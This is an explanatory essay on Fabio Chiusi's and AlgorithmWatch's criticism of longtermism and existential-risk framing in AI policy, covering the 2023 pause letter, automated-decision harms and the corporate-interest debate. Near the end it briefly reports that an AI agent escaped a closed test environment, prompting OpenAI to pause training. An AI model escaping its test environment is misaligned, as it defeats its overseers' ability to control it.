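# Fabio Chiusi's criticism of existential-risk framing in AI policy debates

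## Fabio Chiusi, AlgorithmWatch and the AI warnings of 2023

Fabio Chiusi is an Italian journalist and researcher who studies automated decision-making, the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people. He works with AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with offices in Berlin and Zurich. In a 2023 book on Elon Musk, he criticised longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He argued that it lets people like Musk ignore the harm that automated systems already cause.

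Chiusi's criticism is part of a larger dispute about AI policy. Some researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies warn that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and they want governments to prioritize this risk. Their critics reply that such warnings draw attention, money and regulation away from present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some critics add that talk of extinction benefits the large AI companies. The dispute drew wide attention in the spring of 2023, when two public appeals about advanced AI appeared about two months apart, while the European Union was still writing its AI law.

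### Chiusi's work

Chiusi holds a master's degree in philosophy of science from the London School of Economics and reported on technology for about a decade, with articles in Wired, L'Espresso and la Repubblica. He wrote mainly about internet censorship, surveillance and the effect of digital technology on politics, according to *Fabio Chiusi*, a profile from the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, the Turin research centre where he was an associate from 2014 to 2025. He later worked as a consultant for Tactical Tech, an NGO, and studied AI in journalism for Polis, a media think tank at the London School of Economics. The Polis project was a collaboration with the Google News Initiative, according to the University of San Marino's *Fabio Chiusi*. He has also handled digital policy for an office of the Italian Chamber of Deputies, and he teaches journalism and new media at San Marino.

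At AlgorithmWatch, Chiusi managed the project behind the *Automating Society Report 2020*, a survey of more than 100 automated decision-making systems in 16 European countries. AlgorithmWatch published it with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. In the foundation's *Vast increase of algorithmic systems in Europe*, Chiusi summarized that systems that benefit society had so far been the exception.

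His next project, Tracing the Tracers, spent a year following the software that governments brought in against COVID-19, such as contact-tracing apps and digital COVID certificates. *Tracing The Tracers 2021 report* (Chiusi, 2021) found no sufficient scientific evidence that the apps, the certificates or AI had been necessary to an effective response, though Chiusi granted that some uses, such as in vaccine research and early diagnosis, might have saved lives. He worried most that the pandemic had become an excuse to normalize the monitoring of daily life. His recommendations open with a demand for evidence, clear limits on the scope and duration of future systems, and public visibility into what they do. This standard for judging software already in use is hard to apply to a machine that nobody has built yet.

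By 2024 he was managing a third project, Automation on the Move, on automated systems in migration and border control. That year he and Antonella Napolitano gave a talk against the EU's "technological fortress" at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. According to the summary in re:publica's *Fabio Chiusi*, they argued that adding AI to the border will not solve the problems of migration and will entrench existing discrimination. In 2026 AlgorithmWatch's *Media resources* listed him as a research associate.

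The Musk book, *L'uomo che vuole risolvere il futuro* ("The man who wants to solve the future"), is a 144-page essay subtitled "An ideological critique of Elon Musk". Roberto Paura's April 2023 review, *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo*, quotes several of its passages on longtermism. The passages concern Musk and the ideas around him, and none deals with either of the two appeals of that spring.

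### AlgorithmWatch and automated decision-making

Four people started AlgorithmWatch: the journalists Matthias Spielkamp and Lorenz Matzat, Lorena Jaume-Palasí, and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig. Spielkamp is still its executive director. AlgorithmWatch's *Our Approach* calls the organization's method "evidence-based advocacy". The staff carry out studies and journalistic investigations, draw recommendations from them, and then campaign for those recommendations.

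In 2020, AlgorithmWatch placed two invented job advertisements on Facebook, one for a truck driver and one for an educator, and left the choice of audience to the platform. Facebook showed the truck driver's job to 4,864 men and 386 women, and the educator's job to 6,456 women and 258 men. In *Automated Decision-Making Systems and Discrimination*, a guidebook written for AlgorithmWatch, Jessica Wulf (2022) suggests that the software may have been maximizing clicks and followed gender stereotypes to get them. This explanation remains a guess because, as she notes, Facebook has not disclosed the actual cause.

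Wulf's guidebook also has the clearest definition of the organisation's subject. An ADM system may make a decision by itself, or only support or prepare one. A landlord's program that filters hundreds of applicants for a flat down to a shortlist is an ADM system even if a person then chooses whom to invite. AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto* has a narrower definition, in which somebody designs a way to gather data and gathers it, and algorithms then analyse the data, interpret the result using a model defined by people, and automatically act on that interpretation using a second model, also defined by people.

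A case from Wulf's guidebook fits these steps. In 2021 a woman in the German state of Hesse tried to buy clothes online and pay by invoice. She was around 40, had a good job and, as far as she knew, no negative entries with any credit agency. The retailer asked an outside agency to check her details. The agency's software apparently scored her as too great a risk, and the retailer withdrew the invoice option. When she called the agency, an employee guessed at the reason, saying that women of her age were divorced and therefore destitute. Wulf could not confirm this because the agency had not revealed its model. But if the guess was right, a person had accepted age and gender as signs of whether someone pays her bills, and the software then applied that judgment to everyone.

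This is also why AlgorithmWatch often prefers "automated decision-making" to "artificial intelligence". Wulf argues that the word "intelligence" leads people to attribute something like responsibility to the software, when the responsibility for its decisions lies with those who design and use it. Chiusi takes the same position in his introduction to *Automating Society Report 2020* (Chiusi, Fischer and colleagues, 2020).

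The software need not be advanced. One of Wulf's examples, which involves no machine learning, is an online form on a Bitcoin trading site that rejected a customer named Li because a programmer had required surnames of at least three letters. Six months after he complained, customer service suggested that he add a dot to his name. The warnings of 2023 concerned systems more powerful than any that then existed, so the two camps were often discussing different technologies as well as different dangers.

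### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Paura traces the concept to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A war or an epidemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but it would not be existential if humanity could recover.

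Much of the interest in such risks developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and effort do the most good. In a passage that Paura quotes, Chiusi describes its aim as the greatest quantity of good per unit of money donated, which he calls a utilitarian precept. Many effective altruists apply this precept to people alive now, for example by paying for malaria nets. The results change greatly when the calculation includes people who do not exist yet.

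Longtermism is the view that moral concern should include future people, and it has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, we should take future people's interests into account, along with much else. Few people reject this, and Paura points out that Italy has amended its constitution to protect the interests of future generations. In the strong form, the far future is so large that our effects on it determine what we ought to do, and our effects on people alive today hardly change that conclusion.

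Bostrom set out the arithmetic behind the strong form in a 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for about a century. That makes 10^16, or ten million billion, future lives. Now suppose that some action lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^-8. The expected benefit is the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability:

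10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

That makes the action worth a hundred million lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people today. If one counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the same reduction in risk is worth 80 lives. Nearly all of the action's value therefore comes from people who may never be born.

The multiplication is simple, and the disagreement is about its assumptions. One is that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers deny. Another is that expected value can be trusted when the probabilities are minute. A third is that anybody could tell an action that lowers the risk by one part in a hundred million from one that does nothing or raises it.

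Concern about extinction does not always depend on such figures, however. Paura reports estimates by Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, that climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that AI whose aims conflict with human values has a 1 in 10 chance. These are Ord's own judgments, and there are no past cases to check them against. But if the risk of extinction from AI were close to that high, cutting it by one percentage point would save 80 million of the people now living, in expectation. Even someone who rejects longtermism altogether would then have reason to care, so an objection to strong longtermism does not by itself refute concern about AI, which also depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

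### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first of the two appeals came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology and, according to Paura, one of the research centres that Musk has funded. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter begins by appealing to the Asilomar AI Principles, earlier guidelines that Musk helped to draft and that Chiusi considers steeped in longtermism.

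The open letter's request was narrower than its title suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that research in general could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. It proposed measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it, so that a pause might cover every training run above some threshold, which only a handful of companies could have crossed.

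The letter also dealt with more immediate dangers. It asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and then whether we should build minds that might one day outsmart and replace us. In the FAQs, the institute's staff named discrimination, bias and the concentration of economic power as further harms that deserve work. They also said they supported the EU's AI Act, and wrote that it is possible to deal with both present harms and more powerful systems.

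Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher whom the institute had consulted on the text, also signed. Some of the early names were false because the letter had leaked before its authors could check the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign. The institute's staff wrote that they believed the leading laboratories would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop alone, and no pause took place in the next six months.

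All three men did sign the second appeal, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported more than 350 signatories. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, also mentions executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes that Meta was missing.

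The one-sentence extinction statement has no deadline, threshold or addressee. A company head who signed it committed himself to nothing in particular, whereas signing the pause letter meant asking for a halt to his own company's training runs. The organisers openly wanted attention and hoped to make extinction from AI a more acceptable concern to voice in public. In Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they explained that they had kept the text short because the most severe risks were hard to raise. In Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and said that governments and the industry "need to also" confront the threat to human existence.

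The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the member states' governments agreed on their common position in December 2022. In the spring of 2023, the European Parliament was still working out its own position, including what to demand of general-purpose AI (models that can serve many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT). It voted on 14 June, a year before the final law.

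## Chiusi's argument: longtermism and the harms it passes over

### The argument of the Musk book

Elon Musk opposes most government regulation but has asked for rules on AI. In his book on Musk, Chiusi argues that longtermism lets Musk ask for these rules without helping to make them. Paura's review of the book quotes four passages that contain most of this argument, and Paura supplies the rest in his own words.

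The argument starts from the claim that Musk treats the future as an engineering problem. In the school of thought Chiusi describes, the future is one more human problem that reduces to calculation, probability and axioms, and only engineers and scientists in command can "solve" it. This is called technological solutionism, a term Paura takes from the writer Evgeny Morozov. In *Life in the automated society*, Chiusi (2020) had already used the term against public authorities, to describe an ideology that sees every social problem as a "bug" in need of a technical "fix". When officials present software as a solution, he wrote, it enters the territory of magic, which is very hard to regulate or explain.

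The next premise is that longtermism ranks extinction above other harms. According to Paura, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, always gives a risk that could kill everyone priority over one that could kill 99% of humanity. A wrong exam grade or a delayed benefit payment has almost no weight in this ranking, since neither could end the species.

In the quoted passages, Chiusi himself objects to how this outlook values people. He writes that if each human being is merely a reservoir of value for humanity as a whole, it is a short step to opposing abortion, because an embryo also has a "potential" to protect. Here he is criticizing Musk's mixture of longtermism and pronatalism, the belief that people should have more children.

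Chiusi concludes that Musk can say he supports AI rules, the one exception to his libertarian politics, yet take no part in the debate on the European law and ignore civil society's campaigns against algorithmic discrimination and biometric surveillance (the identification of people by their faces or other bodily features). Musk devotes himself mainly to what Chiusi calls vague petitions of moral principle, such as the Asilomar AI Principles. One of these principles, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, is that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and deserves "commensurate care and resources". Nobody could take a police force to court for breaking that principle, whereas a law can forbid a particular use of face recognition and give people somewhere to complain.

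Besides endorsing principles, Musk, according to Paura, gave tens of millions to research centres that work on the dangers of superintelligence, including the Future of Life Institute, and helped found OpenAI to promote open research on general AI. This spending suggests that he took the danger seriously, and it supports Chiusi's complaint about where his attention went.

According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk hizo que todos hablen de él otra vez*, Musk told his followers that MacAskill's book was worth reading and closely matched his philosophy. This is good evidence that he is a longtermist, but weaker evidence that longtermism kept him out of the European debate, since a libertarian businessman could have other reasons to avoid it.

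Longtermism does not require indifference to the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute shared Musk's fears and still supported the law. Chiusi's premises explain how Musk could worry about AI yet be indifferent to the law, but they do not show that people who worry about extinction will generally be indifferent to it.

Chiusi does not seem to have extended the argument himself to the two appeals of 2023, the pause letter and the extinction statement. Keyword searches of Valigia Blu (a collective blog for which he has written), L'Espresso, the newsletter Guerre di Rete and the Nexa Center's mailing list returned no comment by him on either. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* of September 2025 also criticises longtermism, but Chiusi did not write it.

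### The exam algorithm and other cases from 2020

The *Automating Society Report 2020* best illustrates the harms that Chiusi accuses Musk of ignoring. His introduction opens with hundreds of students protesting against an algorithm in London's Parliament Square in August 2020.

Schools in Britain had closed in March because of COVID-19, so students could not sit their final exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, needed another way to grade them. It did not want to rely on teachers alone because research suggested that they tend to be optimistic, which would have made grades higher than in earlier years.

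Teachers therefore estimated each student's grade and ranked the student against everyone at the school with the same estimate, according to IAPP (2020), an association of privacy professionals. Ofqual then put this information through a formula that adjusted the grades to fit past results, including those of the student's school.

Suppose a student's teachers expected her to get an A, but almost nobody at her school had earned one before. The school's record would lower her grade, however good her own work was. An equally able student at a school with a long history of As would not have her grade lowered this way.

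About 300,000 students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland received their A-level grades on 13 August. In England, the formula lowered 35.6% of results by one grade and another 3.3% by two or more, according to ZDNet's *When algorithms define kids by postcode* (2020). In a chapter on the United Kingdom, Chiusi and Tom Wills report that the formula hurt bright students at schools with poor past results. Private schools gained because they usually select their pupils, have more money and do well in exams.

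The government had a serious case for using a formula. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, argued that inflated grades would devalue the 2020 results and be unfair to the classes of 2019 and 2021. Jones and Safak (2020), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, agreed that there were no good options and that an algorithm could in principle have worked. George Constantinides, an engineer at Imperial College London, said in Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report* (2020) that the way Ofqual's algorithm adjusted for students' earlier attainment was likely to penalise schools that do well at narrowing gaps. Chiusi's position is close to theirs, as he wrote that poorly designed systems waste automation's potential to make decisions more comparable and fair.

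The government soon gave in and used the teachers' grades. Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", but Chiusi blamed people: "the ghost within it is always human". The protest also led about 20 local councils to quietly stop using software that flagged benefit claims as likely fraud.

An Italian case took much longer to put right. According to Chiusi and colleagues, an algorithm the government used for the La Buona Scuola school reform wrongly displaced thousands of teachers, and thousands of appeals were still open in 2020. Two courts ruled for the teachers but disagreed about automation. The Council of State found the software so chaotic that neither the teachers nor the judges could know how it worked, but it was willing to accept a fully automated decision if people could know all the rules behind it. The regional administrative court of Lazio held that software may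 only assist a human official, and called full automation a "deleterious Orwellian perspective".

In his introduction, Chiusi also asks whether some decisions should not be made by software. He suggests that this may be true of some welfare decisions, and that governments may need to ban live face recognition in public places. The technology's rapid spread was arguably the most worrying development in the 2020 report. University of Essex researchers who reviewed British police trials could confidently confirm only eight of the software's 42 matches. The European Commission had considered a moratorium on its use in public but dropped the idea, which Chiusi attributed to a lack of political courage. He later found Musk absent from the broader debate that included this issue.

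Chiusi does not reject all automation. He credits VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, with helping to protect many women, and he cites reports that a Portuguese system cut prescription fraud by 80% in a year. He complains that such cases are rare and that secrecy makes other systems hard to judge.

### Automated border control

Secrecy is also a main theme of Chiusi's later work on the EU's borders. His project Automation on the Move, funded by the German foundation Robert Bosch Stiftung, examined more than 20 EU-funded research projects. AlgorithmWatch's *Automation on the Move* lists their budgets. iBorderCtrl, which cost €4.5 million, developed emotion recognition for border checks. TRESSPASS, which cost €9.3 million, combined travellers' web content with their facial microexpressions to judge how risky they were. ROBORDER spent €8.9 million on unmanned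 vehicles that could patrol borders in swarms.

Chiusi wanted to know how anyone had checked that these systems worked and were ethical. *Automating EU Borders, Broken Checks and Balances* (Chiusi, 2024) describes more than a year of requests to the EU agency that handles the projects' documents. The agency first withheld the method for evaluating ROBORDER's performance, citing public security, but later released it. It never released, even in redacted form, the document that set out how ROBORDER was supposed to operate and what ethical and legal requirements it had to meet.

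He next criticised "biometrics on the move", technology that would identify travellers by their faces, irises or gait without making them stop. Frontex, the EU's border agency, ran a trial at Lisbon airport in 2019. In *The Seamless Surveillance Machine*, Chiusi (2026) writes that six years after the trial ended, AlgorithmWatch asked for the contractor's report on the results. Frontex replied that it did not have one, although it maintained that the trial had succeeded.

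Matija Kontak, a researcher at the University of Zagreb, told AlgorithmWatch that even small error rates matter at this scale. If the software were wrong about one traveller in a thousand, it would misjudge 10,000 of every ten million people who crossed.

The EU's AI Act did little to settle these worries. Basic Thinking's *Grenzkontrollen mit KI* (2024) reports AlgorithmWatch's view that the Act leaves large gaps in border control and migration. Tech Policy Press' *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality* notes that police and migration officials may still use emotion recognition.

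This work complicates the contrast between present and future harms. Writing in 2026, Chiusi concedes that the border he describes does not exist yet, and he cites a 2022 technical roadmap that put such systems six to fifteen years away. He is therefore willing to campaign against a technology years before anyone deploys it. But here he can name the agencies and contractors behind it, point to their budgets, and ask them for their evidence.

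To explain what has gone wrong, his articles of October 2024 and February 2026 criticise official secrecy, ties between Frontex and the security industry, and unproven technical solutions. Neither mentions longtermism or extinction. The link between longtermism and neglect of such harms comes from the Musk book, where it concerns only Musk's priorities.

### Paura's defence of long-term thinking

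Paura agrees with Chiusi about Musk, but he worries that critics will treat all concern for the distant future as a billionaire's fixation. His counterexample is *Now for the Long Term*, a 2013 manifesto from an Oxford commission chaired by Pascal Lamy, the former head of the World Trade Organization. The commission's members included the economist Amartya Sen and Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile. They wanted to reform world institutions to serve future generations, and Paura doubts that anyone would call them extremists.

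He also recalls that people dismissed as alarmism both Bill Gates's warnings about a pandemic and the Club of Rome's warnings in the early 1970s about the effects of endless economic growth. Paura calls the opposite error "presentism". He argues that if critics of longtermism stop thinking about the distant future, people like Musk will design it to suit rich, white, Western men.

This is a fair warning to the critics, but Chiusi does not reject concern for future generations in the passages Paura quotes. Chiusi notes that a placard at the exam protest read "Stop stealing our future", an echo of the climate movement. Paura asks whether it is wrong to consider the risks of future AI if this does not come at the expense of present problems. Chiusi could accept that condition and reply that Musk's concern with future AI did come at their expense.

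Paura weakens the premise about ranking more. The work of MacAskill and Toby Ord counts against the common criticism that longtermists put an asteroid strike above climate change because only the asteroid could kill everyone. MacAskill writes at length about the benefits of decarbonisation. Ord puts the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century at 1 in 150 million, and his estimate for climate change, 1 in 1,000, is 150,000 times as high. A longtermist who accepts these figures has strong reason to care about the climate.

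The premise therefore needs to be narrower. Longtermists can give great weight to a present problem, such as climate change, if it might affect humanity's survival or distant future. A biased grading formula or a border scanner that picks out the wrong travellers probably doesn't meet that condition, at least if one considers each case alone. Strong longtermists would therefore still rank the harms Chiusi studies much as he fears.

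### Extinction as a danger to people now alive

Another objection is that, even if Chiusi is right about longtermism, people can also fear extinction for the sake of those now alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for many years, argued this way in Time magazine in March 2023. He called for a halt because he expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions.

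How much this matters depends on when such systems might arrive. In April 2023, Paura wrote that artificial superintelligence was not around the corner and might never come. Forecasts from late 2026 are very different. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" in November 2026. The update's authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, at over 50% before 2028. Digg reported that month that his provisional estimate was 65%.

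A student who was 18 when Ofqual's formula lowered her grades will turn 25 in 2027. If the forecasters are right, she will live with both kinds of AI, so concern about the more powerful kind is concern for her as well as for her distant descendants. The forecasts are about AI's capabilities, and a very capable system need not be deadly. But they remove an easy reason for dismissing the danger, that it is far in the future.

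This objection does not undermine Chiusi's criticism of Musk, since Musk could have feared for people alive today and still joined the campaigns against biometric surveillance. But to argue more generally against putting extinction first, Chiusi would also have to give a reason to think that the danger is unlikely or that we can do little about it. He gives no such reason in the passages that Paura quotes.

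Chiusi's work on automated decisions contains a principle that could support the other side. In his 2020 introduction, he observed that activists can usually react only once a system is on trial or in use, by which time it may have violated people's rights. He therefore wanted safeguards in place before any pilot began. Applied to the most powerful AI models, the same principle would require companies to show that a system is safe before they build or release it. The pause letter asked for something close to this, although Chiusi has not drawn this conclusion himself.

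## AlgorithmWatch's positions and the claim that the framing serves AI companies

Chiusi has not commented on the pause letter, but AlgorithmWatch has, and it has also argued that talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI. It set out its position in three texts, from 2023, 2025 and 2026. Chiusi wrote none of them, so they are evidence of his colleagues' views.

### The 2023 statement

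AlgorithmWatch's response to the pause letter has no date or named author. It must have been written between mid-April and mid-June 2023, because it endorses an expert brief that Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) lists under 14 April, and it describes the European Parliament, which voted on 14 June, as still working on its position.

AlgorithmWatch called systems like ChatGPT a huge step forward and warned that anyone who plays down their abilities also plays down their risks. It was concerned about discrimination, breaches of privacy, the exploitation of workers in the Global South, energy use, cheaply produced disinformation, and a market that only a few rich companies can afford to enter.

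Matthias Spielkamp, the executive director, said that "horror scenarios" were designed to distract people from these dangers. He called the possibility of AI getting out of control "extremely unrealistic", without giving an argument. AlgorithmWatch traced the scenarios to longtermism and gave this as one reason for not supporting the pause letter. Angela Müller, its head of policy, added that a six-month break would not undo the harm that companies' investments had already set in motion. She expected the break to strengthen a private monopoly on defining "ethical" AI. Müller was right that a pause would not undo existing harm, but the Future of Life Institute had not proposed it for that purpose.

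AlgorithmWatch wanted the developers of general-purpose AI to have legal duties. It took these duties from the April brief, which Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak and six other experts wrote and 55 more signed. Suppose a bank buys access to a large model and uses it to build a program that screens loan applications, and the program scores women lower because of patterns in the model's training data. The bank did not choose that data and probably cannot inspect it. If the law covers only the finished loan program, the bank carries all the responsibility, while the developer collects its fee and relies on a disclaimer.

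In the brief, the experts therefore asked for rules covering the product's whole life, starting with the developer's choice of data and design, and for an end to such disclaimers. AlgorithmWatch added that the bank would remain responsible too. The experts also wanted a definition that covered more than chatbots, and they warned against narrow tests that companies could pass by ticking boxes. Kak told the Mozilla Foundation that the Act should set a precedent by treating general-purpose models as "high risk". That summer, AlgorithmWatch helped to run a workshop that led to its further recommendations for the final negotiations, *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023).

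The brief and the pause letter had more in common than AlgorithmWatch acknowledged, since both would have placed demands on a few large developers before they released their models to the public.

### The 2025 position paper

Two years later, AlgorithmWatch took a milder position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that the organisation takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously. But they gave three philosophical reasons against making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus of debate.

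Loi and colleagues call it technological determinism when people begin by saying that AGI might exist one day, soon treat it as something that will exist, and then ask only how to prepare for it. Voters and parliaments never get to decide whether anyone should build it. Loi and colleagues cite Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's calculation that the effective mental work of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year.

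This is a fair complaint about company heads who present their own plans as inevitable, but it does not apply to people who want to stop AI development. In a footnote, Loi and colleagues list Eliezer Yudkowsky as a pessimistic determinist and cite his Time article, whose title calls for shutting AI development down. Someone who thought AGI was inevitable would have no reason to call for a shutdown.

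The charge of false precision concerns the probabilities used in the multiplication behind strong longtermism. We know the odds of a coin toss from counting many tosses, whereas a probability for AGI comes from asking experts for their opinion. Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists favour dangers that are easy to model, though they concede that this needs empirical research. They describe a slower route to collapse, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can no longer deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

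The objection is sound against anyone who treats a guess as a measurement. But if nobody can reliably estimate how likely a catastrophe is, Spielkamp had no reliable basis for calling it "extremely unrealistic" in 2023. "About as plausible" is also an estimate, and the paper gives no method for reaching it.

The third objection is that preventing extinction is not a neutral policy, even though almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Loi and colleagues argue that the expected-value calculation behind it depends on a particular view of ethics. The calculation adds up lives and welfare, which can be quantified, but has no good way to include dignity or rights. On a rights-based view, a border agency may not degrade a traveller just because the total benefit to other people is greater, whereas an expected-value calculation would always justify it if the benefit were large enough.

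Loi and colleagues come closest to Chiusi's book in a note on MacAskill's work, where they object to treating people as bearers of value and not as ends in themselves. Chiusi had objected to treating each human being as a reservoir of value for humanity. He and Loi's group also link longtermism to neglect of present harms and doubt that engineers can solve political problems. But someone who believes in rights can fear extinction too, since a machine that killed everyone would violate everyone's rights. Loi and colleagues leave room for this view, as they accept that future people matter and direct their criticism at the mathematics.

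The two AlgorithmWatch texts differ on the danger and on motive. In 2023 the organisation called warnings about the end of humanity "devoid of any foundation" and politically motivated. The 2025 text grants that long-term risks exist and says that longtermism "conveniently" suits the companies, a claim about its effects that does not require anyone to have planned them. The text does not explain the change, but it says that highly capable models already demand urgent governance, so advances in the models may have played a part.

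### Kayser-Bril's comparison with tobacco

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, returned to the question of motive in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. His April article opens with cigarette executives meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, and other industries copied them. In March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube were still arguing in court that the evidence against allegedly addictive products was too weak.

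He argues that AI companies protect themselves by drawing attention to harm that might happen, so that the harm already happening looks small. The nuclear industry protected itself in the opposite way, by always playing down the real catastrophes it was responsible for.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is circumstantial. Executives including Musk called for a moratorium in March 2023 and none of them observed it, while the AI Act, then under negotiation, threatened the industry's profits. He also recalls that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop plans for a high-speed railway in California. He doubts that there was a secret meeting in 2023 and thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept promoting it.

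The broken moratorium is weaker evidence than Chiusi suggests, because each company was under competitive pressure not to stop alone. The hyperloop story is about one man, who did not run any of the three leading laboratories.

### Four versions of the corporate-interest claim

The claim that the warnings benefit AI companies can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

One version of the claim is that the warnings advertise the product. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, the linguist Emily Bender called the extinction statement a media stunt that made the technology look far more powerful than it was. Supporting this version would require showing that the companies exaggerated, or that customers and investors paid more because of the warnings. AlgorithmWatch shows neither in its texts, and in 2023 it warned against underrating the models. The models' progress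 since then has made the charge of exaggeration harder to sustain.

The evidence about investors is better, and it comes from later events. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This shows that the warnings are compatible with a high price, but not that they raised it. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has also attacked the more sensational kind of alarm, complaining in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024.

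The warnings may also make the companies look like the only ones competent to control AI. Kayser-Bril makes this claim, and Müller's remark about a monopoly on "ethical" AI suggests something similar. Evidence for it would include companies using the danger to argue for policing themselves, or for rules that shut out competitors. The AlgorithmWatch texts offer little such evidence, but some exists elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that his strategy of improving the industry by example works better if Anthropic is the leading company.

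A dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is mixed evidence for the claim that existential-risk framing serves AI companies. Such models are cheaper than paid access to a company's own system, and harder to control once released. In July 2026 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Declining may have protected its sales, but Google and OpenAI depend on the same business model and signed, so commercial interest alone does not predict which side a company takes.

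Loi and colleagues argue that companies risk little financially by worrying about existential risk. They reason that if AI stays controllable, profits are safe, and if it does not, humanity is extinct and profits no longer matter. Discrimination or pollution, by contrast, can lead to fines and lawsuits now. A test of this argument would compare what companies spend on each kind of problem. Loi and colleagues instead looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025 and found fewer research openings on the effects of AI on society than on speculative dangers. They call this a qualitative inspection, and vacancies on a single day are weak evidence of how a company spends its budget over a year.

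Their argument also leaves out cases where an AI system escapes its developer's control and does damage short of extinction, which people can sue over. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control. Acting on the warnings can also put a company at a disadvantage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped a closed test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

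The most serious accusation is that the companies issued the warnings to weaken regulation. This is a claim about intention, so it needs support from internal documents, witnesses or a consistent record of lobbying. Spielkamp asserted it in 2023, and Kayser-Bril cites timing and the hyperloop as support. Vice reported that in the week before Altman signed the extinction statement, he threatened that OpenAI might "cease operations" in the EU because of the AI Act. He evidently disliked that law, but he said so openly, which would be odd if the warnings were meant to divert attention from it.

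Anthropic's record is mixed. The Center for AI Safety says the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as opposing any federal law that would block most stricter state laws or weaken companies' liability for harm.

### Warnings from people outside the companies

All four versions fit the extinction statement better than the pause letter. The heads of the three leading laboratories did not sign the letter, which makes it less likely that it was meant to protect those laboratories.

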